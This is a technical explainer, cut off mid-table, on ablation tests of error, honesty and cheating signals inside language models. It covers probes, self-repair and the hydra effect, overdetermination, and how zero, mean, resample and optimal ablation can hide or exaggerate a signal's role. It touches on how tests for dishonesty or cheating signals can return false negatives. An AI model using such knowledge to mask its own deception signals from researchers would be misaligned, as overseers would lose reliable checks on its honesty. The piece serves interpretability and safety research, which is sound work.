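# Self-repair and compensation in ablation tests of error and honesty representations

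## How ablation is used to test whether an internal signal matters

Researchers use ablation to find out what one part of a neural network contributes to its behaviour. They replace that part's activity while the network runs, let everything else compute as usual, and compare the output with that of the intact network. The reasoning resembles that of lesion studies in neuroscience, a parallel that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues call appealing in *The Hydra Effect* (2023).

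Safety researchers have found patterns of activity inside language models that differ between right and wrong answers, between true and false statements, and between honest work and cheating. Such a pattern might help prevent errors, lies or cheating, or it might be a by-product that the rest of the model doesn't use. Researchers often use ablation to test which is true. Sometimes the model behaves much the same after the pattern is ablated, which could mean that the pattern was unused, but there are other possible explanations.

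Suppose a language model answers geography questions and sometimes adds a correction on the next line. Asked for the capital of Australia, it writes "Sydney", starts a new line, and writes "Correction: Canberra". It corrects itself on 40 of 100 questions that it first gets wrong. Researchers record its internal activity at the line break and find a pattern that is strong after wrong answers and weak after right ones. They want to know whether the pattern contributes to the corrections.

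### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token position it maintains a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers works on these vectors. The layers do not overwrite a vector; each one computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give the rule for the vector after layer $\ell$, which in slightly shortened notation is

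$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell .$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m_\ell$ is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). After all $L$ layers, the vector is the sum $h_L = h_0 + \sum_\ell (a_\ell + m_\ell)$, where $h_0$ stands for the token. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. If layer 10 of the example model adds a mark of error at the line break, layer 20 can still read it there.

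An attention head carries information from one position to another. At each position it computes a query vector $q$ and compares it with a key vector $k$ at that position and every earlier one. A softmax function turns the scores $q \cdot k / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of these vectors, into positive weights that sum to one. The head collects content from the positions according to these weights and adds the result to the stream. At the line break, one head might fetch "Australia" and another "Sydney".

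An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix: $m = W_2\, g(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. This lets it combine information in the vector to produce new information, such as a signal that this city is not this country's capital.

Normalisation keeps the numbers in a steady range. In the model McGrath and colleagues studied, the last step before the output divides the vector by its root mean square, $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}$, where $d$ is the length of the vector, and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, deleting one contribution slightly rescales all the others. A final matrix turns the normalised vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into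 probabilities. The example model tends to correct itself when "Correction" has a higher logit than competing tokens at the line break.

### Readable and used

A property such as "the last answer was wrong" may be spread across many numbers in the residual stream. Many researchers assume that it lies along a direction, a unit vector $w$ whose dot product with the residual stream vector, $w \cdot h$, is large when the property is present and small when it is absent. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings but not others.

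Researchers usually find a direction by training a probe. In the example, they would collect the vectors $h$ at the line break after many right and wrong answers, label them, and fit a simple classifier, $p(\text{wrong}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$, where the sigmoid maps any number to a value between zero and one. The fitted $w$, scaled to length one, is the candidate error direction.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's written reasoning on a mathematics problem would end in a wrong answer. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.95, meaning that if it were given one piece of reasoning that led to a wrong answer and one that led to a right answer, it would rate the first as more likely to be wrong 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When asked for its confidence,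 the model rated its wrong reasoning 4.55 out of 5 on average and its correct reasoning 4.87.

A probe this accurate shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. If the example model goes wrong mostly on obscure countries, the probe may be detecting obscurity rather than error. Yuan and colleagues guarded against this problem by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. In four ordinary language models, wrong reasoning received a higher average error score than correct reasoning on the same problems. In a fifth, a version of DeepSeek-R1 built for step-by-step reasoning, the difference went the other way but was not statistically significant, and only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts. Even a probe that detects error itself may be detecting a leftover of earlier processing that no later component takes as input.

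Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a wide gap between what probes can read and what affects the answer in a transformer that counts objects in images. They trained probes to read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, and swapped activations between images with different counts to see whether the answer changed. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90 percent accuracy, but swapping the activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the swaps changed the answer even though the probes did poorly. They tentatively suggest that attention in the last layers no longer carries information from the object positions to the position that produces the answer. Similarly, in the geography model, a mark of error at the position of "Sydney" in the last layer cannot affect the correction, because no attention head remains to move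 it to the line break.

The gap also appears in a language model instructed to deceive. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. Of the 100 features that aligned best with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped 1 percent. The larger effect of the shared features is not surprising, since they were chosen partly because the answer was sensitive to them. The 6 percent result is more informative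 because it shows that much of what the probe reads has only a small influence on the answer.

### Restraining and driving

These results explain why researchers turn from probes to ablation. With a direction in hand they can subtract the part of the activation that lies along it,

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w ,$$

and let the model run on from $h'$. The new vector has no component along $w$ and is otherwise the same.

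The result researchers should expect from an ablation depends on what the signal does. A signal restrains a behaviour if some later part of the model takes it as input and makes the behaviour less likely as a result. In the example, an MLP might detect the error direction at the line break and raise the logit of "Correction". Removing the signal should then produce more uncorrected errors, say 90 in 100 instead of 60. Likewise, if a signal of dishonesty or cheating restrains the model, removing it should lead to more lies or more cheating.

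A signal can also drive a behaviour, meaning that the response to it makes the behaviour more likely. The pattern at the line break might feed a component that keeps later text consistent with a doubtful answer, so the model goes on to write about Sydney's parliament. A probe would separate right from wrong answers just as well in this case, but removing the pattern would reduce uncorrected errors.

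*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) explicitly tests the prediction that removing a signal that restrains an output makes that output more likely. The study looks for features that respond to sentences that break a rule of language, then sets those features to zero. This must make such sentences more probable, and by more than removing the same number of random features does. Well-formed sentences must also stay about as probable as before, so that general damage to the model isn't mistaken for a specific effect.

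*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tests the hypothesis that an internal signal drives a bad behaviour. It examines a 160-million-parameter model at a stage of training where the model does worse than chance on a forced choice involving repeated names. A direction in the model's activations encodes whether a name has appeared before. If that direction caused the bad choices, removing it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290 when the experimenters subtracted the direction once, and to 0.230 when they subtracted four times as much. Subtracting random directions made almost no difference, so if anything, the encoding direction was reducing the number of bad choices.

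It also matters where in the text experimenters ablate. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes a real counterpart of the invented signal. Activity at the answer carries both the answer and any evaluation of it, so experimenters who damage it cannot tell which of the two mattered. The line break after the answer is not part of the answer, yet putting back the activity at that position is enough to restore error detection.

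Published arguments do not always distinguish between a signal that restrains errors and one that drives them. Yuan and colleagues call their error signal "diagnostic, not causal" because four interventions failed to make the reasoning meaningfully more accurate. Two of these, choosing among several attempts by probe score and asking the model to try again when the probe flags an error, leave the signal in place. A third mixed activations from correct and faulty reasoning in equal parts and cut a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65 percent to zero, damage too general to reveal much about one signal. The fourth, which is closest to ablation, subtracted the error direction during generation. Subtracting it exactly once moved accuracy from 53 to 55 percent in the smaller model and from 60 to 61 percent in a seven-billion-parameter one.

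All four interventions were tests for higher accuracy, the result expected if the signal drove the errors. If the signal restrained errors, subtracting it should have lowered accuracy, but the single subtraction didn't do that either. The outcome is therefore close to a null result for both hypotheses, meaning that the ablation produced no detectable change in behaviour. What one can conclude from it depends on one's other assumptions.

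### The argument from a null result

Suppose the researchers ablate the error direction in the geography model and count 39 corrections in 100 wrong answers, down from 40 before the ablation. They need four premises to conclude that the signal plays no part in the corrections.

1. The ablation removed the signal.
2. The value put in its place was neutral and did not itself push the output either way.
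3. No other component compensated for the loss, and no copy of the signal remained.
4. The measurement could have detected a change if there had been one.

Therefore the signal plays no part in the behaviour.

Each premise can fail.

- **Removal:** the ablation may delete only the direction that one probe happened to use, as Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found when new probes, trained on the ablated activations, recovered their original accuracy.
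- **Neutral replacement:** whatever stands in for the signal, whether zero, an average or a value from another input, may happen to raise the logit of "Correction" and so hide the loss.
- **No compensation and no copy:** a later attention layer may take over from an ablated one, which McGrath and colleagues named the hydra effect, or a second mark of error at the position of "Sydney" may supply the same information.
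- **Detection:** there may be too few wrong answers to reveal a modest change, or the model may correct itself so rarely that it has almost nothing to lose.

When any of these failures hides a real effect, the result is a false negative. A small sample alone can cause one. With 100 wrong answers in each condition and a correction rate of 40 percent, the difference between the two conditions' correction rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, assuming the runs are independent, so a true drop of 10 points would usually go undetected.

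The third premise has a deeper problem, which comes from the counterfactual idea of cause that ablation relies on. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces this idea to David Hume and David Lewis, on which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Mueller points out that Lewis considered such dependence sufficient for causation but not necessary. Ablation can therefore miss causes when an effect has several, each sufficient by itself. Suppose the example model writes "Correction" if the error direction is strong, and also if a separate head retrieves "Canberra" and detects a mismatch with the answer given. When both happen, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both would look unused if tested one at a time, even though the correction depends on having at least one of them. Barez and colleagues draw the practical conclusion in their survey that unchanged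 performance after removing a property does not establish that the model had no use for it.

Some of the premises are fairly easy to check. Testing more questions reduces statistical uncertainty, and training a new probe on the ablated activations shows whether the information is still linearly readable there. Neither check rules out compensation. A model that compensates keeps making corrections at the old rate, so a larger sample only makes the researchers more certain that the rate didn't change.

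## Direct effect, total effect and the measurement of self-repair

Researchers can detect some kinds of compensation by comparing how much a component adds to the intact model's output with how far the output falls when they ablate that component. If the output falls by less than the component added, later parts of the network have made up some of the difference.

### Two ways to measure an effect

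Consider one attention head in the geography model, at the line break after a wrong answer. Let $u$ be the text so far, $Y$ the logit of "Correction", and $z$ the output of the head $Z$. The researchers replace $z$ with another value $z'$, an intervention that they write as $\mathrm{do}(Z = z')$. McGrath and colleagues define the total effect of this replacement as

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z')) - Y(u).$$

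Everything after the head is free to respond, so this is what an ordinary ablation measures. To get the direct effect, researchers replace the head's output and also hold every other component, $M$, at the value $m(u)$ that it had in the intact run:

$$\mathrm{DE} = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z',\, M = m(u))) - Y(u).$$

In a transformer, researchers can calculate the direct effect without running the model again. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logit is one too, with one term per component, as long as the divisor $\sigma$ in the last normalisation stays fixed. The head's term is $z \cdot v / \sigma$, where $v$ is the vector for "Correction" in the final matrix, with the normalisation's learned constants multiplied in. Replacing $z$ with $z'$ therefore gives

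$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{(z' - z) \cdot v}{\sigma}.$$

Researchers also use "direct effect" for the term $z \cdot v / \sigma$ itself, which is the amount the head adds to the logit. Under this definition, the formula above gives the change in the head's direct effect, written $\Delta \mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$.

Only components at the position where the model predicts the next token can have a direct effect on that token, because an attention head must first move information there from any other position. A representation of error at the position of "Sydney" therefore has a direct effect of zero on the token after the line break, however much the correction depends on it.

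### Calculating self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the change in the logit and the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

Suppose the head adds 2.0 to the logit of "Correction". The researchers replace its output with one that adds nothing, so $\Delta \mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}} = -2.0$. The logit falls by only 0.5. Self-repair is $-0.5 - (-2.0) = 1.5$, so later changes restored 1.5 of the 2.0 logits.

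If the model had a 40 percent chance of writing "Correction" and no other logit changed, a fall of 2.0 in that word's logit would cut the chance to 8 percent. A fall of 0.5 would cut it to 29 percent, and a sample of 100 wrong answers would usually be too small to detect that drop.

Rushing and Nanda divide self-repair into changes in the direct effects of later heads, changes in the direct effects of later MLPs, and a remainder that they assign to the final normalisation. In the example, a later head might go from adding 0.2 logits to adding 1.1, which restores 0.9, and an MLP might go from subtracting 0.8 to subtracting 0.3, which restores 0.5. That leaves 0.1 of the missing 1.5 logits for the normalisation.

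Other outcomes are possible for the same head:

| Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0 | Later changes restore nothing overall |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 2.0 | Complete repair |
| +0.4 | 2.4 | Overshoot: the logit ends higher than before |
| −3.0 | −1.0 | Later components do worse without the head |

Rushing and Nanda call the last outcome "downstream breakage". One would expect this if later components needed the head's output as an input.

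### The hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects in a seven-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements, and cut each statement off before the fact that completes it. For example, one prompt names Honus Wagner and ends just before the sport he played professionally.

They measured the importance of every attention layer and MLP by its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect was how much the layer's output added to the logit of the model's most likely token. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and recorded the change in that logit, repeating this with 15 alternative prompts. In both cases they first subtracted the average logit across the vocabulary, because adding the same amount to every logit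 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers, and the two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers. The total effect had been expected to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes what a layer adds to the output and may also disrupt later layers that use it.

To locate the cause, they ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. When they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added substantially more to the logit than it had in the intact model. The direct effects of the other later attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLPs lowered the logit less than they had before.

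McGrath and colleagues considered these first examples largely anecdotal, so they ablated every layer on all 1,209 prompts. For each ablation, they added up the changes in the later layers' direct effects and compared the sum with the ablated layer's direct effect. The relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line accounted for 92 percent of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how complete it was. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

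The 70 percent combines the hydra effect proper, in which a later attention layer takes over, with the weaker opposition from MLPs. The mix varied with depth, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs. The same gap between direct and total effect can thus come from quite different networks, as McGrath and colleagues illustrate with a toy model whose output is

$$y = x + f(x, u),$$

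where $x$ normally equals the input $u$. In one version $f = -x$, so a later component always cancels $x$ and the output is always zero. In the other, $f = 0$ as long as $x$ is intact, and $f = u$ when it is not, so the output is always $u$. Setting $x$ to zero changes nothing in either version, and the direct effect of $x$ is the same in both. Yet $x$ supplies the whole output of the second network and none of the first's.

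Early layers showed the reverse pattern, with large total effects and almost no direct effect. They matter mostly through what later layers do with their output. A researcher who relied only on the direct effect would dismiss some of the layers the model depends on most.

Self-repair does not require dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so favors networks that still work without any one part. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and compensated anyway, so researchers cannot assume that models trained this way are free of self-repair. Dropout may still have contributed in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, where Wang and colleagues had earlier found backup heads and suggested that dropout produced them. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components by accident, which would also favor robust networks, but they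 did not test this.

### Single heads on general text

The Chinchilla results do not show whether self-repair occurs only in factual recall, or only after ablations as drastic as removing a whole layer. Rushing and Nanda addressed both possibilities by ablating one attention head at a time on The Pile, a large collection of general text used to train language models. They used a million tokens for models in the Pythia and GPT-2 families and fewer for others, including Llama-7B.

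For each token, they measured how much a head added to the logit of the word that actually came next. They then replaced the head's output with its output on other text and measured the logit again. Since the other text was usually unrelated, the replacement output had a direct effect close to zero.

A head tends to have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, and on the rest there is little to repair. Rushing and Nanda therefore averaged self-repair over the 2 percent of tokens on which each head's direct effect was highest. In all the models, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on these tokens. It appeared even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention head or MLP follows and only the final normalisation can respond.

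The repair was usually partial, and it varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. For two heads, self-repair was clear on average but widely scattered. A third had substantial direct effects that bore no clear relation to the change in the logit, which might mean that later components compensated almost completely for its removal. On some tokens the repair exceeded the original direct effect, so the model predicted the next token better without the head.

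This variation makes it hard to correct for self-repair. Rushing and Nanda reject a uniform 70 percent rule for late heads as plainly inconsistent with their data, so researchers cannot take the 70 percent from the Chinchilla model, assume that the measured drop for any late head is 30 percent of its true contribution, and scale it up. Even an average percentage is hard to calculate, because dividing by a direct effect near zero produces enormous values. When Rushing and Nanda did report percentages, they limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100.

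They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* and argue that most of the apparent repair comes from components that already oppose the signal before it is removed.

Researchers can tolerate partial repair when they want to find the components that matter most for a task. Rushing and Nanda point out that importance varies so much between components that even a large underestimate rarely changes which ones stand out. Partial repair is a bigger problem in a test of a single error or honesty signal, because researchers compare the result with zero rather than with other components. Rushing and Nanda also caution that they studied only the repair of direct effects on the next token, so their measurements don't establish how much repair to expect when a signal influences honesty over a whole answer.

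### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a head would be if it had a high direct effect but later components completely repaired its loss, and whether such a head would be important or irrelevant. Philosophers have debated the same problem for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a standard case in which two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second holds his fire because he sees her pull the trigger. He would have fired if she had not, so the dictator's death does not depend on her action even though she killed him.

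Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause produces the effect and thereby prevents a backup from producing it. Mueller classifies the hydra effect and backup heads as pre-emption. He says ablation would find the first cause but miss the backup, unless researchers ablated the first cause beforehand. His claim holds only when the backup compensates incompletely, as it did in the Chinchilla model. If the backup compensated fully, researchers who ablated the components one at a time and looked only at the output would miss both.

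Lewis's solution was to look for a chain of dependence. Once the first assassin's bullet is in the air, the second has already decided not to shoot, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. Later theories generalise this approach by holding part of the situation fixed. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts a definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in which a factor can count as a cause if changing it would prevent the outcome while certain other factors keep their actual values. In this example, if we hold fixed that the second assassin did not shoot, the dictator would have lived without the first shot.

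Researchers measure the direct effect by the same logic, holding every other component at its value in the intact run. A backup head that was inactive in that run stays inactive, so the ablated head's contribution becomes visible. But this also freezes components through which the head normally acts. Path-specific ablation, covered in a later section, lets researchers choose which components to freeze.

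In overdetermination, unlike pre-emption, both causes operate at once, as when the error direction and the head that retrieves "Canberra" would each have triggered the correction alone. In Mueller's example, two neurons excite a third. Either can push the third neuron close to its maximum, so removing one barely changes it, even though no backup becomes active and no later component compensates. Comparing direct and total effects would not reveal the problem either. The direct effect of removing one neuron would be close to zero because neither writes directly to the output, and the total effect would be close to zero because the third neuron barely changes.

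Overdetermination can also arise when contributions simply add up, if researchers count decisions instead of measuring logits. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two marks of error each add 1 to the margin by which "Correction" beats its nearest competitor. Deleting one cuts the margin from 2 to 1, and the model still writes "Correction". Now suppose each mark subtracts 2 after a right answer. Replacing one mark with its value from a right answer changes the margin to $-2 + 1 = -1$, so the model no longer writes "Correction". Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that in an idealised additive model, even without repair, every such replacement can reverse the decision when no single deletion does.

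It is unclear how often this happens in large language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in such a model. He thought causes usually add, which would make each of them detectable. That is a good reason to measure logits as well as behaviour, because in the example the margin halves while the decision stays the same. Mueller also recommends adding a signal where it is normally absent. If researchers insert one mark of error after right answers and the model begins to "correct" those answers, the mark can influence corrections even if deleting it has no effect.

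### Contribution and dependence

A null result can lead people to confuse what a component contributes in the intact model with whether the behaviour depends on it. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, the philosopher Ned Hall argues that ordinary talk of causes similarly mixes two relations. An event may help produce an effect, or the effect may depend on it, and either can be true without the other.

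In his example of production without dependence, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle, and Billy throws a smart rock with sensors and its own propulsion. The smart rock will correct any deviation so that the bottle breaks exactly when and how it was planned to. Suzy's throw is perfect, so the smart rock never intervenes. Her throw breaks the bottle, although the outcome would have been the same without it. Similarly, a head whose ablation is completely repaired contributes to the output, although the output would be the same without it.

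Dependence without production is especially relevant to signals that work by suppressing something else. Hall imagines Suzy flying a bomber while Billy, far away, shoots down an enemy who would otherwise have stopped her. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but nothing passes from Billy to the bomb. In the geography model, the error direction might switch off a head that would otherwise make the model continue writing about Sydney's parliament. That could be enough to make "Correction" the most likely next token, even if the error direction added nothing to its logit. The error direction would then have no direct effect on "Correction", but the model would make fewer corrections without it.

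The right question for a restraining signal therefore depends on the claim researchers want to support. If developers want to know whether a model would lie more after further training erased its honesty signal, they are asking about dependence, and the total effect is the right measure. Any backup should remain free to respond, because it would also be there after the training. A well-measured null result would be reassuring, at least for the kinds of prompts they tested and as long as the training left the backup intact.

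Researchers who instead claim that the signal is a by-product, or that a model doesn't use its own awareness of an error, are making a claim about what the signal contributes in the intact model. A total effect of zero doesn't show that it contributes nothing, because a signal that produces the behavior in the intact model can have a perfect backup. A direct effect of zero doesn't show this either, because a restraining signal usually works through later components. Researchers need to hold possible backups at their original values while letting the signal's normal route respond.

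Knowing whether a component normally contributes to a behavior can also help predict when the behavior will depend on it. Suppose the error direction normally produces the corrections, but a head that retrieves the right capital takes over when researchers remove the direction. For famous countries, the ablation changes nothing. For obscure ones, the head may have no capital to retrieve, and the corrections would then depend on the error direction. If most of the test questions concern famous countries, the average effect of the ablation will hide this dependence.

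## What zero, mean and resample ablation put in place of a signal

An ablation always puts something in the signal's place, because later layers need some number as input. In the geography model, suppose the strength of the error direction at the line break, $w \cdot h$, is 5 after "Sydney" and 1 after "Canberra". Researchers can set it to any value $v$ by computing

$$h' = h + (v - w \cdot h)\,w .$$

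Setting $v = 0$ gives the directional ablation described earlier. The new value, as well as the loss of the old one, may affect whether the model still writes "Correction".

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion means later components lose information about the prompt. Spoofing means the replacement gives them false information, so the model processes the prompt as if it were a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training. Researchers want to measure deletion, but spoofing can exaggerate or hide it. If the replacement were 6, the error signal would be stronger than before and the corrections would probably continue.

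### Zero ablation

Zero ablation needs no other data, but it assumes that zero is neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of the components behind particular tasks, notes that there is no reason to expect this and therefore repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. In the geography model, the value along the error direction is 1 after a right answer and 5 after a wrong one. Zero ablation gives a 0 to later components, which have previously received only values between 1 and 5.

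Zero ablation can also remove something unrelated to error. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, separates a head's output into its average over reference prompts and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both. If later layers need the average to work properly, the model may stop correcting itself even though the average carried no information about errors. The study uses zero ablation as a deliberately severe test and takes a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are completely switched off.

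A third problem is that removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda measured this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The divisor shrank on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 98.75 percent under mean ablation and on 90.66 percent under resample ablation. Even a 2 percent enlargement would add 0.3 to a logit of 15. Zero-ablating another head in the same model sometimes raised the logit of the correct word, even though the head had been adding to it.

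### Mean ablation

For mean ablation, researchers average a component's values over a reference dataset, then replace its value on every test prompt with that average. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this deletes the information that varies across the dataset and preserves whatever is constant.

The dataset therefore determines what the ablation removes. If the researchers average over wrong answers only, the mean is about 5, and the ablation puts back the signal they meant to remove. The model keeps making corrections, which looks like evidence that it didn't use the signal. Averaging over all the model's answers is better, but if three quarters of them are right, the mean is $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 5 = 2$, which is closer to the value for a right answer (1) than for a wrong one (5).

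The signal averages 3 over a balanced dataset, but it may never take that value in an ordinary run. Suppose an MLP promotes "Correction" only when the error direction is above 4. Inserting the average of 3 never triggers it, but inserting individual values drawn from the same dataset would trigger it half the time. McGrath and colleagues describe mean ablation as inserting the average activation, and resample ablation as averaging the effects of different activations. The two methods agree when the output responds linearly to the signal, but they can differ when there is a threshold.

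### Resample ablation

In resample ablation, researchers run the model on a second prompt, called the donor, and save the component's value. They then run the original prompt with the saved value inserted, repeat this with other donors, and average the results. McGrath and colleagues think this is probably the most principled of the usual methods because every inserted value occurs naturally.

The result of resample ablation depends on the donor. A donor with another wrong answer supplies another 5, so almost nothing changes. A donor with a right answer supplies a 1, so later components may respond as if "Sydney" were right. If half the donors have right answers and half have wrong ones, half the runs are hardly ablated. Suppose donors with right answers reduce corrections from 40 to 10 in 100. The mixed set would reduce them only to about 25, a drop that a small sample could easily miss.

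A value that is natural in the donor prompt may also conflict with the rest of the original prompt. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention, including copying activations between prompts, often produce representations unlike the network's natural ones. This is sometimes harmless, but it can activate pathways that are inactive in ordinary runs.

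In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared zero, mean and resample ablation with their own method in language and vision models. Each method did the least damage in some settings, but resampling usually did the most. Spoofing could explain this, since a donor often supplies specific information that is wrong for the current prompt.

### Optimal ablation

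Li and Janson propose replacing the component's value with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x; a),\, M(x))\big].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction for prompt $x$, $M(x; a)$ is its prediction with the component set to $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. Researchers usually have no formula for $a^*$, so they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in models, does this for up to 1,000 steps.

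No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the constant $a^*$. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the expected losses of constants, and none of those constants has a lower expected loss than $a^*$. Li and Janson conclude that any additional loss under zero, mean or resample ablation is due to spoofing.

They tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1 percent of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7 percent of the loss from resampling and 33.0 percent of the loss from mean ablation. Most of the damage from the usual methods on this task therefore came from spoofing.

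Optimal ablation has its own risk in a test for a null result. If the researchers optimise the constant on wrong answers only, the best constant may be close to 5, because that value keeps the model making corrections. They also need right answers in the dataset, to penalise a constant that causes false corrections.

### The dose of an ablation

Ahmad and colleagues compare replacement values by placing them on a common scale. They take a matched pair of prompts, such as a true statement and a false version of it, and record the signal's value on each. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two values and $D$ the partner's value minus the original's. A replacement $v$ then has the dose

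$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{D}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the original value in place, a dose of 0 is neutral between the two classes, and a dose of −1 gives the partner's value. In the geography model, the original is the wrong answer "Sydney", with a value of 5, and the partner is "Canberra", with a value of 1. The midpoint is therefore $m = 3$ and the difference is $D = 1 - 5 = -4$. Setting the signal to zero is equivalent to a dose of $2 \times 3 / (-4) = -1.5$.

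| Replacement after "Sydney" | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Original, or a donor with the same value | 5 | +1 |
| Midpoint of the pair | 3 | 0 |
| Mean when three quarters of answers are right | 2 | −0.5 |
| Value after "Canberra" | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.5 |

Zero ablation therefore gives later components a stronger sign of correctness than a right answer does, which could exaggerate the importance of the signal. It could also understate that importance by strengthening the evidence of error. If the direction had a value of 1 after wrong answers and 5 after right ones, setting it to zero after a wrong answer would have a dose of +1.5, and the model would probably keep correcting itself.

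Ahmad and colleagues applied the scale to four models with seven to nine billion parameters as they judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the effect on the verdict. The midpoint for these neurons was rarely zero, so zero ablation was rarely neutral. Mean ablation was neutral on average when the reference set was balanced, but individual doses reached a magnitude of 5.1.

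Such large doses occur when the two values in a pair are close together. Suppose the value along the error direction is 2.5 after a wrong answer about an obscure country and 2.1 after the right one. The midpoint is 2.3, so inserting the overall mean of 3 gives a dose of $2(2.3 - 3)/(-0.4) = +3.5$. Mean ablation therefore strengthens this pair's error signal far beyond its original level.

They found a similar spread in GPT-2 Small on the task of naming the other person. Mean ablation of two important heads had median doses of +0.03 and −0.00, but the dose fell outside −1 to +1 on 40 percent of prompt pairs for one head and 8 percent for the other.

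For resample ablation, they predict the dose from the donor's activation. A balanced set of donors should produce doses clustered around +1 and −1, so the average dose is about 0 even though few individual runs have a dose near 0. The variance would be 1 if every dose were exactly +1 or −1, but they report variances between 1.35 and 2.48 for the neurons in the four larger models.

The replacement value matters because later components respond to it. Ahmad and colleagues report that this response is roughly proportional within the natural range. Researchers with matched pairs can avoid choosing an arbitrary value by setting the signal to each pair's own midpoint. If they use one constant for all prompts, they should also count "corrections" after right answers. A constant removes the signal's difference between right and wrong answers, but it can still make corrections more or less common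 after both.

The scale has been tested only on narrow tasks with two possible answers. A dishonesty signal that develops over a long answer may not have a single midpoint, and Ahmad and colleagues do not settle how their results apply to generated text.

### Choosing donor prompts

Copying an activation from a donor prompt tests only what differs between that prompt and the original. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with a prompt about the location of the Colosseum. Using an Italian translation as the donor would reveal where the model represents the language, while using a prompt about the Louvre would reveal where it represents the landmark.

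For an error signal, the ideal donor differs from the original only in whether the answer is right. This is hard to achieve because changing the answer also changes its words. Several donors together can separate these differences in the geography model:

| Donor | What differs from "capital of Australia: Sydney" |
|---|---|
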